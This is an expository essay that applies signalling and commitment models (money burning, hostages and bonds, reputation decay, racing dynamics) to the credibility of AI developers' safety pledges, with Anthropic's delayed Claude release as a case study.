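Companies usually both make statements about safety and spend money on it. Austen-Smith and Banks (2000) studied this combination in *Cheap Talk and Burned Money*. They started from a standard model by Crawford and Sobel, in which a speaker knows something the listener doesn't and wants the listener to overestimate it slightly.

Suppose each firm has a caution score between 0 and 100, with all scores equally likely, and only the firm knows its own. Each firm wants customers to give it a score 10 points above its true one. Its loss is the square of the gap between the score it wants and the score customers give it.

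If talk is free, firms can't credibly announce exact scores, since they would all add a few points. At most two claims can be credible, "below 30" and "above 30", and customers estimate the scores of firms making them at 15 and 65, respectively. A firm with a score of exactly 30 wants customers to think its score is 40, which is 25 points from either estimate, so either claim suits it equally. Firms below 30 prefer the first claim and firms above 30 prefer the second.

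Burning money can reveal every firm's score. Suppose a firm with score *t* burns 20*t*, in the same units as the loss. Burning enough to look one point more cautious would cost it 20 more and reduce its loss by only 19 (from 100 to 81), while burning only enough to look one point less cautious would save it 20 but increase its loss by 21. Each point costs every firm the same amount, and the scheme works because a more cautious firm gains more from a higher score. Advertising works for good tuna under the same condition.

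But on average, firms do worse by burning enough to prove their scores than by saying nothing. Averaged over all scores, a firm's loss is 1,100 with full revelation, 408 with the two free claims, and 933 if customers ignore everything and credit every firm with 50. *Optimal signaling with cheap talk and money burning* (2017) has a similar general result, that in the equilibria that are best for the speaker, the speaker never burns money to reveal everything. So if companies can choose how to communicate, we should expect even fairly cautious ones to be vague about safety.

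*A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Kartik, 2005) corrects an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem, which held that the speaker could always add burned money at the top of the scale and still use the same number of distinct free claims below it. The corrected theorem guarantees this only with one fewer claim, though full revelation is still possible. Kartik also proved that, except in knife-edge cases, burned money can't make talk credible where listeners would otherwise ignore it. If the speaker can burn only a little, the outcome stays close to what talk alone would achieve, so a token expense probably adds little credibility to a safety statement.

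The model also leaves out the most troublesome kind of firm, the opportunistic developer that wants to pass for a careful one. Even the least cautious firms in the model want customers to believe they are only slightly more cautious than they really are.

### Safety spending is rarely pure waste

Most safety spending buys something, so an observer judging it as a signal has to subtract whatever any developer would get back from it. Suppose a firm announces a safety programme of 300, of which 120 goes on security and reliability work that would pay for itself in any AI business. The firm has burned only 180. In the five-year example, an opportunistic firm would do the same, because the 250 it gains from trust is more than the 180 it burns.

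Spending can still work as a signal when it is useful in itself. *Advertising and Limit Pricing* (Bagwell and Ramey, 1988) models an established firm that wants to convince potential competitors that its costs are low. The firm advertises more than it otherwise would if advertising raises demand, but doesn't advertise at all if advertising is pure waste. Safety spending may work similarly. If so, the signal is how much more a company spends on safety than a purely commercial developer would.

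Work that is harder for an opportunistic firm to imitate is also a much cheaper signal. The testing programme separated the types of firm within one year at a cost of 62.5, while burning money costs at least 250 and works only if breaches come to light fairly quickly.

This last condition may be the hardest for AI developers to meet. People can judge a can of tuna by eating it, but they can't tell from using a chatbot whether it failed an internal test before its release. They might never find out, since a model can break a company's safety rules without causing any visible harm. Rosenstock notes that a cost can help keep a fakeable signal useful if honest firms can bear it, but that this relies on enough repeated dealings with the same actors. Repeated dealings don't help much if customers learn nothing about whether the company kept its promises.

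Spending that exposes breaches sooner is therefore worth more than its price suggests. If a company pays independent testers and lets them publish what they find, a breach might come out after one year instead of four. In the example, this moves the firm from a row of the table where no amount of spending is enough to one where 250 is enough. Spending the same money on a safety advertising campaign would leave the firm in the same row.

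### The delayed release of Claude

The best-known costly safety signal from an AI company is Anthropic's delay in releasing its first Claude chatbot. *Inside Anthropic, the AI Company Betting That Safety Can Be a Winning Strategy* (Perrigo, 2024) reports that the company finished training the chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 staff. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, decided to continue internal safety testing instead of releasing it. About three months later, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which set off a rush of investment. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

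One of the three case studies in CSET's brief covers companies' behaviour around large language models. In it, Imbrie, Daniels and Toner compared Anthropic with OpenAI and argued that Anthropic had made its safety commitments more credible by delaying a model's release and accepting a potential loss of revenue. The comparison later contributed to a dispute on OpenAI's board. The brief classed the loss as an instalment cost. That fits while the delay lasted, since each month brought a further loss, but Anthropic could have ended the losses at any time by releasing the model. Once the delay was over, the loss was an ordinary sunk cost.

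Perrigo writes that Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back likely cost the company billions of dollars, and that many people in the AI safety community took it as a sign that Anthropic put safety ahead of money. In February 2026, NDTV reported Amodei saying that Anthropic had held Claude back for fear of starting an arms race. He called the decision "very commercially expensive" and said the company probably gave up its lead in consumer AI as a result.

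However, a signal is evidence of what the sender was willing to pay at the time, and the billions are a figure from hindsight. Amodei knew that releasing Claude could bring fame and fortune, according to Perrigo, but hardly anyone in the summer of 2022 could have foreseen how well a chatbot would do that winter. If Anthropic expected to lose 20 and lost 2,000, it showed that it was willing to lose 20. Outsiders can't easily recover the expected figure. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of release decisions, assumes that the cost of delay varies by laboratory and release and can't be observed directly, so it tries a range of values.

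The delay can also be read as a commercial investment in reputation, much like Nelson's advertising. Jack Clark, Anthropic's policy chief, told Perrigo that the company's essential bet was to show that "a safer technology makes more money". The delay could still have value as a signal, since the good firms in Nelson's theory also expect to profit from advertising. But an opportunistic firm could make the same investment if it expected to profit before anyone caught it. The AI Now Institute's *AI Company Anthropic Amends Core Safety Principle Amid Growing Competition in Sector* quotes a harsher version of this reading from Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, who described a "veneer of safety" that the company used to market itself.

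The marketing explanation fits the timing rather poorly, because few people outside Anthropic knew in the summer of 2022 that Claude existed. A company that only wanted credit for restraint would have done better to announce the model and then refuse to release it. However, accounts of the motive rest largely on what Amodei has said since, and a small company might have had ordinary reasons to keep testing a new product. The delay is probably decent evidence that Anthropic's leaders cared about safety in 2022, but much weaker evidence of how much they would have given up for it.

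The way the delay ended also limits what one can infer from it. In Amodei's account, Anthropic waited until another company released a chatbot, judged that the race had begun, and then released its own. The world "probably" gained a few months. A careful firm might well do this, since holding back no longer prevented anything, but a firm that cared only about market share would do the same. The delay is therefore evidence that Anthropic held back when it thought it was ahead, but little evidence of whether it would hold back after a competitor had moved.

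Claude 3 was by some measures the most capable public model when Anthropic released it in March 2024. In *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a forum debate, participants argued over whether the company had privately assured people that it would not push the frontier forward. One participant observed that nobody had quotations of such assurances, and did not think Anthropic had violated its commitments on releasing models.

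OpenAI had also held back a model, releasing GPT-2, an early language model, in stages over several months in 2019. According to the newsletter article *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Clark was then OpenAI's policy director and argued publicly for the delay, while Amodei led the team that built the model. Both had left for Anthropic by the time OpenAI launched ChatGPT, so the GPT-2 delay may have been a better sign of how cautious they would be later than of how cautious OpenAI would be. Similarly, forgoing revenue in 2022 gave Anthropic's managers no financial reason to hold back a later model.

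## Hostages and bonds: costs that change what a firm will do later

A hostage is something a company will lose if it breaks a promise, which gives its later managers a financial reason to keep that promise. If the hostage is money, economists call it a bond.

### Why businesses post hostages

*Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) explains why ordinary trade may need hostages. Some trade requires a specialised investment, such as a machine that makes parts for only one customer. Once the supplier has built the machine, the customer can cancel its order and leave the machine nearly worthless. A supplier that expects this will charge more or refuse to build it.

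Economists had paid more attention to credible threats, such as investments that keep rivals out of a market, than to credible commitments. Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, attributed this to an assumption, common among economists and lawyers, that courts enforce promises cheaply and knowledgeably. In his view, long contracts always leave things out, so businesses need other ways to make each side want to continue the relationship.

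In a numerical example of his model, a supplier spends $15 on special equipment for each part ordered and another $20 if it makes the part. The customer orders before knowing what the part will be worth to it, and any value from $0 to $100 is equally likely. Suppliers compete, so the price just covers their expected costs.

If the customer can cancel for free, the supplier has to charge $50. The customer then takes delivery half the time, and the $30 margin on those deliveries just covers the cost of the equipment. But the customer also cancels when the part is worth between $20 and $50, even though it would cost only $20 to make.

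Now suppose the customer forfeits $15 to the supplier if it cancels. The supplier can charge $35 and still break even, and the customer takes delivery whenever the part is worth more than $20. Putting its own money at risk raises the customer's expected gain from $12.50 to $17, so a company may post a hostage without anyone forcing it to.

The $15 makes the customer bear the supplier's loss from cancelling, but the customer still cancels when the part isn't worth making. A bond behind a safety pledge usually has a stricter purpose, so it has to be large enough that the company never finds it worthwhile to release a failed model.

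Williamson distinguished two uses of a hostage. It screens customers before a deal if only reliable ones are willing to post it, and it bonds a customer after the deal by making cancellation expensive. Screening corresponds to the separating outcome in a signalling model, but Williamson was mainly interested in bonding.

Two firms can also each make investments that depend on the other's business. Williamson's example is oil companies that supply one another in different regions. Suppose a company buys fuel from its partner at 2 a unit and sells the partner the same amount at the same price, and its own fuel costs 1 a unit to make. If the fuel it buys is worth slightly less than 2 this month, it would like to refuse delivery. It accepts because refusing would end the whole arrangement, including its own sales, on which it makes 1 a unit. Each company keeps its own plant, so neither holds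 anything of the other's that it could refuse to return. A safety pledge to the public rarely has this symmetry, though two developers that depended on each other's business might achieve it.

### The hostage game

In *Commitments by Hostage Posting*, Raub (2009) modeled hostage posting as a game between a trustor, who decides whether to rely on someone, and a trustee, who would gain by abusing that trust. For example, the trustors could be customers and the trustee an opportunistic developer, in a year when one of its models fails the safety test. The developer would get nothing if customers stayed away, $100 million if they trusted it and it held the model back, and $250 million if they trusted it and it released the model. Customers would do best if they trusted the developer and it held the model back, and worst if they trusted it and it released the model.

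With no hostage, the developer would release the model. Customers can work this out, so they stay away and the developer gets 0. Both sides would have preferred a kept promise. Raub then added an opening move:

1. The developer decides whether to post a hostage, which is worth *K* to it.
2. Customers see what it has done and decide whether to trust it.
3. If they trust it, the developer keeps its promise or breaks it. It loses the hostage only if it posted one, customers trusted it and it broke the promise.

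To solve the game, start from the last move. A developer that has posted the hostage gets 100 by keeping its promise and 250 − *K* by breaking it, so it keeps the promise if *K* is more than 150. Customers can see this and trust it. At the first move, therefore, the developer posts the hostage, because it gets 100 by doing so and 0 otherwise. In Raub's notation, the condition is

*K*₂ > *T*₂ − *R*₂,

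where *T*₂ is the trustee's whole payoff from abusing trust (250) and *R*₂ its payoff from honouring it (100).

A hostage can be anything the trusted party would hate to lose. Raub borrows an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper wants to free a prisoner but fears the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner can solve the problem by confessing to something the kidnapper could use for blackmail. A company does something similar when it gives an outsider embarrassing documents about itself to publish if the company breaks its word.

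### How large a bond has to be

In Raub's simple game, a developer that breaks its promise always loses its hostage. Suppose instead that its chance of being caught and made to pay is only one in two. A bond of 200 then costs a developer that breaks its promise only 100 on average. To offset a temptation of 150, the bond has to be at least 150 ÷ ½, or 300.

| Bond | Opportunistic firm keeps the promise | Opportunistic firm breaks the promise | What it does |
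|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 150 | Breaks |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | Has nothing to gain by breaking |
| 400 | 100 | 50 | Keeps |

At 300 or more, the result is the same as when the forfeit is certain. Both types of firm post the bond and keep the promise, so customers can rely on the promise without learning the firm's type.

A bond of 200 gives customers neither assurance nor information. If they trusted any firm that posted it, both types would post it, and the opportunistic firm would then release its failed model. The opportunistic firm would gain 150 from being trusted, compared with 100 for the careful firm. Customers who understood this would ignore the bond, even though it is larger than the temptation.

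The necessary bond grows as the chance of detection and punishment falls, from 1,500 when the chance is one in ten to 15,000 when it is one in a hundred. Better monitoring can therefore greatly reduce the bond a firm needs to post.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) deals with a similar problem in government, where an official can gain from a bribe but may be caught. The government can deter bribery by paying higher wages, which give the official more to lose, and can recover the cost by charging an entrance fee for the job. The fee is in effect a bond that the official earns back through years of honest work.

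### Binding, compensating and signalling

A hostage binds the trustee by making abuse of trust less attractive. It may also compensate the trustor for a loss and signal something about the trustee that the trustor can't see. Raub's simple game leaves out these other effects, but *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (Raub 2004) includes them in a larger model.

In one of Raub's examples, a new employee might leave soon after the employer has paid for training. An agreement to repay part of the cost on leaving early binds the employee and compensates the employer. Buying a house near the office also binds the employee, since moving again would be expensive, but it doesn't compensate the employer. The purchase may also be a useful signal. Someone who expected an offer from a distant employer would be reluctant to buy, because owning the house would weaken their position in negotiating with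 that employer.

Compensation matters most when things can go wrong without dishonesty. For example, a hospital might rely on a model that passed its test but turns out to be faulty. If such faults are likely enough, the hospital will want some of its losses covered, even if the developer has good incentives. Raub found that in such cases the hostage has to be worth something to the trustor, and he cites laboratory experiments in which compensation had a strong effect on trust.

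Raub's main result for signalling is that posting a hostage can show that a trustee is reliable only if posting costs a reliable trustee less than an unreliable one. In his model, a reliable trustee has no opportunity to abuse trust, while an unreliable one does. The costs of posting include legal work, losing the use of the money while it is tied up, the risk of not getting it back, and the loss of freedom to respond to events. The trustee bears these costs even if it keeps its word.

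The size of the bond alone can't separate careful developers from opportunistic ones. An opportunistic developer that posts a bond of 300 and keeps its promise gains the same 100 as a careful one. Raising the bond to 3,000 doesn't change this, because neither expects to lose it. Suppose instead that arranging the bond costs the careful developer 20 and the opportunistic one 120. The careful developer then gains 80 by posting it, while the opportunistic one would lose 20 and so doesn't post it. If arranging the bond cost the opportunistic developer only 60, it would post the bond too.

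Investors might create such a difference in costs. Those who backed an opportunistic firm because they expected it to release every model might demand better terms before letting it put 300 into a bond against a release. Whoever holds the bond might also create a difference by insisting on seeing records that an opportunistic firm would prefer to hide. But any large company can probably hire lawyers and set up an escrow account for about the same price, so a bond will often be better evidence of whether a firm will keep this promise than of what kind of firm it is.

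### When an honest firm can lose its bond

In Raub's simple game, a trustee that means to keep its word will post a hostage of any size, since it never expects to lose the hostage. Raub thought this implausible. Employers who ask for training costs back, for example, usually ask for only part of them. In his larger model, the trustee can also lose the hostage through bad luck, which explains why there is a limit to what it will post.

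A developer might lose its bond because a tester misread a result, or because the agreement took the bond after any serious accident. Write *q* for the chance that a firm loses the bond despite keeping its promise, and *F* for the size of the bond. Being trusted is worth 100, so, ignoring the cost of posting, the firm will post the bond only if

*qF* ≤ 100.

Accidental loss also weakens the deterrent, because keeping the promise no longer makes the bond safe. If the chance of losing it after a breach is still one in two, breaking the promise adds only ½ − *q* to the risk. The bond therefore deters a temptation of 150 only if

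(½ − *q*)*F* ≥ 150.

| Chance that an honest firm loses the bond | Smallest bond that deters a breach | Largest bond an honest firm will post |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | No limit |
| 10% | 375 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 500 | 500 |
| 25% | 600 | 400 |

At 20%, only a bond of exactly 500 meets both conditions, and the expected loss equals the firm's entire gain from being trusted. Above 20%, no bond works, because honest firms refuse any bond large enough to deter dishonest ones. Making it easier to punish a developer on weak evidence can therefore backfire if it raises the number of false findings more than the number of true ones.

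### Reputation as a hostage

Most companies that make safety pledges post no bond, but many have a reputation to lose. Klein and Leffler worked out when the risk of losing it is enough to make a firm keep its promises. They assumed that no court enforces those promises and that every customer hears about a breach before buying again.

Even then, they found, losing customers may not punish the firm. If competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production, the firm makes no profit on future sales and loses nothing by giving them up. To give the firm something to lose, customers have to pay a premium above the costs that it could recover by closing down. Klein and Leffler compared this premium to "protection money". By this reasoning, a developer that sells access to its models at cost has little to lose if customers leave, unless it expects to profit from them later.

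Suppose trust is worth 100 a year to the developer indefinitely, while a breach brings it 250 this year and nothing from trust afterwards. If *r* is the annual rate at which the firm discounts future profits, Klein and Leffler's condition for keeping the promise becomes

250 ÷ 100 < (1 + *r*) ÷ *r*.

At a discount rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 21, so a breach is worthwhile only if it brings in more than 21 times the profit of an honest year. The developer keeps its promise at any rate below about 67%. A firm that urgently needs cash may have a higher discount rate than that. A firm whose breaches often go unnoticed needs a larger premium to keep its promise.

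Competitors can't win customers by charging less than the premium price, because customers would take the lower price as a sign that the seller intends to cheat. Competitors instead spend money on their brands, paying for signs, celebrity endorsements and luxurious carpets cut to fit a particular shop, which would be worth little to anyone else. They keep spending until the cost of building a brand equals the value of the premiums it will bring in. Honest firms then earn only a normal return on their investment, but a firm that cheats loses the value of its brand.

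Brand spending can therefore both burn money and create a hostage. An advertising campaign is a sunk cost, but if it succeeds, the firm owns a brand that is valuable only while customers trust it.

The hostage is the future profit a firm would lose by breaking its promise, not the money it spent on its brand. Suppose a developer spends 1,000 on its brand and can then charge an extra 100 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the brand is worth 1,000, far more than the 150 the developer would gain by breaking its promise. If a cheap competitor later arrives and the developer can charge only an extra 10 a year, the brand is worth 100, and breaking the promise would leave the developer 50 better off.

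Klein and Leffler think customers can still learn from the original spending. Customers seldom know a firm's profit margins, but they can see expensive advertising and infer that the firm expects enough future profit to pay for it. The advertising is then evidence about the firm's incentives, whereas in Nelson's theory it was evidence that the product was good. Evidence about incentives goes out of date when the market changes.

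Other assets can serve the same purpose without anyone having to hold a sum of money. A fast-food chain may own the land under its restaurants and rent it to franchisees, so that a franchisee who loses the franchise also loses much of the money they put into the building. Similarly, a developer that has adapted its products and sales staff to cautious customers such as hospitals would lose much of that investment if it became known for breaking safety promises. A developer that sells several products may also have more at stake if customers who are angry about one stop buying the rest.

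Reputation is weak security for a promise when everyone knows when the relationship will end. In the last year the firm has no later sales to lose, so it would break its promise, and customers who expect this refuse to trust it. Keeping its promise the year before would therefore earn the firm no trust in the last year, so it would break its promise then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. The argument fails if nobody knows which year will be the last. But a developer that everyone expected to stop selling to the public after its next model would find it hard to offer its reputation as security.

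Klein and Leffler recognize that an explicit contract with a penalty may cost less than relying on reputation when an outsider can measure quality cheaply. Such a contract might work for a promise to withhold any model that scores above a certain level on a named test, but a promise to develop AI responsibly probably has to rely on reputation.

### What can go wrong with a hostage

The holder of a bond may have a reason to take it unfairly. *The Hostage Problem*, by the economist David Friedman, gives the example of someone who orders rice for delivery in a month. A deposit discourages the buyer from backing out, but it encourages the seller to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays the deposit instead, the buyer has a reason to refuse delivery. Friedman's solution is for the buyer to hand over his eldest son as a hostage, as medieval kings did. The seller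 gains nothing by keeping the boy, but the buyer badly wants him back.

Williamson makes the same point with a king who loves his two daughters equally and must offer one as a hostage. He should offer the ugly one, because he would miss her just as much and the holder is less likely to want to keep her.

The same reasoning favours paying a developer's forfeited bond to someone who has no say in whether a breach occurred. A competitor who stood to receive the money would have a financial incentive to allege a breach. However, paying the bond to an uninvolved party, such as a charity, does not compensate the customers. In Raub's model, compensation becomes more important as the risk of accidents rises. The danger of bad faith rises too, because a dishonest holder has more accidents to exploit.

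A holder may also be too friendly or too weak to punish a breach. In Friedman's account of the twelfth-century English civil war, John Marshal promised to surrender a castle to King Stephen if no help arrived within three days. He gave Stephen his son William as a hostage, then used the time to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he could make more sons. Stephen had come to like William and let him live.

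Stephen had overestimated how much John would mind losing the hostage. He also had nothing to gain by killing William once John had broken the agreement, and John might have behaved differently if he had expected Stephen to do it anyway. A developer may likewise gamble that a sympathetic trustee it appointed, or a government that depends on its products, will not enforce a penalty. An automatic forfeit avoids this problem, but it prevents the holder from forgiving an honest mistake.

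The people who decide whether to break a promise may not be the ones who lose something when it is broken. Friedman retells the Norse myth in which the gods want to tie up the wolf Fenrir. The god Tyr puts his right hand in the wolf's mouth as a guarantee that they will let him go. They don't, and Tyr loses his hand. In Friedman's explanation, Fenrir underestimated how badly the gods wanted him bound. The promise was probably also easier for the other gods to break because only Tyr would lose a hand. A chief executive who expects a large bonus from a release might similarly be willing to forfeit a bond posted with shareholders' money.

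The parties may disagree about whether a breach occurred. A developer that promised not to release a failed model might run an easier version of the test, or let selected customers use the model and call it a trial. Williamson warns that a party can comply with the wording of a contract while withholding information or doing the bare minimum. The threat of a long dispute also reduces the value of a bond. If the developer expects to bargain a forfeit of 300 down to 150, the bond deters it no more than a bond of 150 would. If the chance of detection is also one in two, the stated bond would have to be 600 to create an expected loss of 150.

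Many firms can't afford a large enough bond. *Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies shortage of cash, alongside moral hazard and legal restrictions, as a limit on bonds that a firm would forfeit if it damaged the environment. A firm that promises to pay later doesn't need the cash at the start, but it can't lose more than it has. If its assets are worth 120 when it breaks the promise, a penalty of 300 will take at most 120.

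Shogren and his co-authors looked to employment for alternatives, including wages that rise over time, which give a worker more to lose from early dismissal. A developer could similarly build up a bond by letting customers hold back 30 of its revenue each year. But reaching 300 would take ten years, and the customers would then hold money they might want to keep.

Finally, a bond makes it expensive for a firm to change its plans for good reasons. If the safety test turned out to be faulty, the developer might have to hold back a harmless model worth 150 or forfeit 300. Raub adds that the trustor can exploit the trustee's loss of flexibility. For example, once an employee has moved house, the employer can break promises about working conditions. Similarly, a regulator could make a test stricter after a developer has posted its bond.

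Businesses often deal with this by agreeing on how to revise a contract. Williamson quotes a 32-year coal supply agreement in which the parties accepted that unforeseen events might make the terms unfair. If that happened, either party could give written notice, and if they couldn't agree on a remedy within 60 days, the matter would go to arbitration. The agreement counted a gap of more than 10% between the contract price and the market price as hardship.

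A safety pledge can include an escape clause of this kind, releasing the firm under stated conditions, but an opportunistic firm will also try to use it. If the developer could use the clause to avoid forfeiting its bond in one in three detected breaches, a bond of 300 would cost it an average of 100 per breach. The bond would have to rise to 450 to deter a temptation of 150, and higher still if the clause were easier to invoke.

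## Models of changing firms: new leaders and stronger competition

The signalling models described so far assume that a firm's aims stay the same until it has to choose whether to keep its promise. A developer may not face that choice for years.

Two kinds of change can later undo a pledge. In a type shift, the firm's aims change after it sends the signal, for example because new leaders take over. With growing temptation, the aims stay the same but breaking the promise becomes more profitable. Patell and Guest distinguish the two in their paper on states, and their "power shift problem" corresponds roughly to growing temptation.

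The earlier condition for keeping a promise was *F* ≥ *T* − *v*. A type shift lowers *v*, the value the firm puts on its word, and growing temptation raises *T*. Either change can leave the forfeit *F* too small.

### How long a signal lasts

In Patell and Guest's model, State B must decide whether to start a preventive war against State A, at a cost of *c* to itself. Suppose State B is sure that State A is restrained today, but there is a chance *p* that State A turns aggressive before its AI is ready. If State B holds off, it loses *V*ᴮ with probability *p*. It therefore holds off only if *pV*ᴮ ≤ *c*, which means

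*p* ≤ *c*/*V*ᴮ.

A hospital deciding whether to rely on a developer makes a similar choice. If the hospital would lose 20 by doing without the product and 100 from a broken promise, it can accept up to a 20% chance that the developer has changed for the worse. If it would lose 1,000 from a broken promise, it can accept only 2%. Customers who would lose more from a broken promise therefore stop relying on the same signal sooner.

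Patell and Guest present this result as a problem for tied hands, but it applies poorly to that case. A forfeit large enough to deter an aggressive state would also deter a restrained state that turned aggressive. The threshold matters if trust depends on a belief about type, or if new leaders want the gains more than anyone expected when the forfeit was set.

The chance of a change also builds up over time. Suppose a signal proves that a firm is careful today. Each year a careful firm has a 10% chance of turning opportunistic, and an opportunistic firm has a 2% chance of turning careful. If an observer's belief that the firm is careful is *x* this year, and no news arrives, next year it should be

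0.90*x* + 0.02(1 − *x*) = 0.02 + 0.88*x*.

| Years since the signal | Belief that the firm is careful |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.61 |
| 7 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.40 |

The belief that the firm is careful drops below one half after about seven years and settles near 0.17. The belief about a firm that had proved itself opportunistic would rise towards the same figure, so in the long run the signal makes no difference. These rates are invented, and the result is sensitive to them. If careful firms turned opportunistic at 5% a year, the belief would take between 16 and 17 years to fall to one half, and at 20% it would take about three years.

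Decay also makes the signal harder to justify. In the five-year example of burned money, any sum between 250 and 500 separated the two types. If customers accept no more than a 20% chance of a change and review that chance at the start of each year, they trust the firm for only three years. Trust is then worth 300 to the careful firm instead of 500, and only sums between 250 and 300 separate the types. If a breach took two years to come to light instead of one, the opportunistic firm would gain 350 and no sum would separate them.

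The smooth decline is an average over many firms. A single firm is more likely to change abruptly, perhaps when its board replaces the chief executive. Suppose a careful firm has a 20% chance each year of getting a new chief executive, and half of the newcomers make it opportunistic. The firm's chance of becoming opportunistic is again 10% a year. But an observer who can see who is in charge should stay confident that the firm is careful until the chief executive leaves, and then immediately lower that probability to one half.

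### Names that outlast their owners

Outsiders can't always see who is in charge of a firm. *What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name, which carries the record of past service. Customers in the model don't see when a name is sold, so a new owner can buy a good record that someone else earned, and there is always an active market for names.

Tadelis found no equilibrium in which only good owners buy good names, so a good name may not be reliable after a sale. Tadelis (2001), in *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information*, reached a similar conclusion for short-lived clients and successive generations of owners. The price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better owners still can't distinguish themselves by the names they buy.

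Outsiders would almost certainly notice the sale of a large AI company, but they might not notice if a few people who used to argue for delaying releases left. The company would then keep the reputation those people had helped it earn.

### Why reputations fade

Even without a change of owners, a firm's reputation may not last. In *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) studied a long-lived player, such as a firm, that deals with a series of short-lived players, such as customers. The firm is either a committed type, which always behaves the same way, or a normal type, which maximises its own payoff. Customers see only noisy signals of its conduct. They proved that a normal firm can't permanently keep a reputation for conduct that would be against its interest in a one-off dealing, and that customers almost surely learn its type in the end.

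This happens because customers who are nearly certain that a firm is committed will attribute one bad result to chance, so the firm loses almost nothing from a single lapse. If it keeps lapsing, the bad results add up until customers realize it is not committed. When customers can see conduct perfectly, a single lapse exposes the firm and they can punish it immediately, so its reputation can last. The theorem concerns the long run, and a patient normal firm may profit from its reputation for a long time before losing it.

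Cripps and colleagues concluded that a model of lasting reputations needs something that keeps renewing customers' uncertainty. Unseen replacement does this. In a survey chapter, Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, set out a simple version of a model they had published in 2001. A normal firm can make an effort, at a cost, while an inept firm never does. Effort makes a good result more likely, raising its probability from *ρ*ᴸ to *ρ*ᴴ. Each period the firm survives with probability *λ*. Otherwise a new one takes its place unseen, and the newcomer is normal with probability *μ*₀. If normal firms always make the effort, customers who gave the firm a chance *μ* of being normal should, after a good result, revise this to

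*λ* × *ρ*ᴴ*μ* / (*ρ*ᴴ*μ* + *ρ*ᴸ(1 − *μ*)) + (1 − *λ*)*μ*₀.

The fraction updates the belief on new evidence in the usual way, and the rest of the formula allows for the chance that the firm has since changed.

The earlier decay example follows the same rule, with a 12% chance of replacement each year, a one-in-six chance that a newcomer is careful, and no new information about the firm. Suppose the firm also faces a yearly outside review, which a careful firm passes 90% of the time and an opportunistic one 60%. If the firm passes every review, the belief that it is careful is 0.80 after three years and 0.72 after ten. Without reviews, it would be 0.73 and 0.40. A failed review in the fourth year would cut the belief from 0.80 to 0.46. Even a fairly lenient review is therefore very useful after a few years.

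Customers' fear that a firm has changed can also keep it honest. Without replacement, customers might become 99.9% sure of a firm, and a failed review would lower this only to 99.6%. If replacement is possible, they can never be more than 90% sure, and a failed review lowers this to 63%. Because the firm then always has something to lose, Mailath and Samuelson find an equilibrium in which a normal firm always makes the effort, provided the effort costs little enough. Without replacement, it does not keep making the effort. But this comparison assumes that customers respond only to their current belief about the firm's type. If they could organise a boycott after every bad result, they could give even a firm they knew to be normal a reason to make the effort.

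Replacement can produce cycles too. In another model in the survey, customers see conduct perfectly, and each firm is either committed to good conduct or normal. With the replacement rates from the decay example, customers see a 2% chance that a firm that has just behaved badly is committed. Good conduct in each of the next five periods raises this to 6%, 12%, 23%, 42% and 76%. While the figure is below 50%, a normal firm behaves well just often enough that customers see a 50% chance of good conduct in each period. Once the figure passes 50%, a normal firm exploits customers' trust by behaving badly. An opportunistic firm may therefore keep a series of promises to build trust that it can later exploit.

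A firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news customers receive. Mailath and Samuelson describe a model by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn in which a firm's quality occasionally changes, and the new quality depends on how much the firm has been investing. If customers learn mainly from breakthroughs, a firm may invest to improve a poor reputation, then invest less once its reputation is good. If they learn mainly from breakdowns, it may invest to protect a good reputation but stop trying to repair a poor one. People learn about safety mostly from breakdowns, so a developer that has lost the public's trust may have little commercial reason to become careful again.

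### When breaking the promise pays more

A careful firm can break its promise even if its managers and their values stay the same. The careful developer in the running example values keeping its word at 200, so it keeps its promise when releasing a failed model would bring in 150. If the market grows until release would bring in 400, the developer does better by releasing the model. A bond of 150, which was just large enough to deter an opportunistic firm at the start, no longer deters even the careful one, because after losing the bond it would still have 250, more than the 200 that keeping its word is worth to it.

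| Smallest forfeit that keeps the promise | Temptation of 150 | Temptation of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm values its word at 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Firm places no value on its word | 150 | 400 |

A bond of 300 is enough to protect the promise if either the firm's type shifts or the temptation grows, but not if both happen. The two changes may well happen together, since investors who see that the firm could gain 400 by breaking its promise have a reason to replace managers who would forgo that gain.

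Observers can learn little about this risk from the original signal. The signal may show that a firm values its word enough to resist a temptation of 150, but a firm that values its word at 200 could have sent the same signal as one that values it at 1,000.

Competition is a likely reason for temptation to grow, and models of technology races show how. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without disaster if it wins. The team with the highest value of capability minus safety level wins. A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if a rival does, and 0 if there is a disaster, so *e* measures how much a team minds losing.

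Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team cuts safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so

*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

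or full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five choose 0.2. If they minded losing half as much, two teams would choose full safety.

All the teams in this model have the same aims, and none wants a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues describe a "ratchet effect" in which each team trims its precautions slightly in response to the others. A pledge made when there were two developers could therefore fail when there are five, even if nobody's character has changed.

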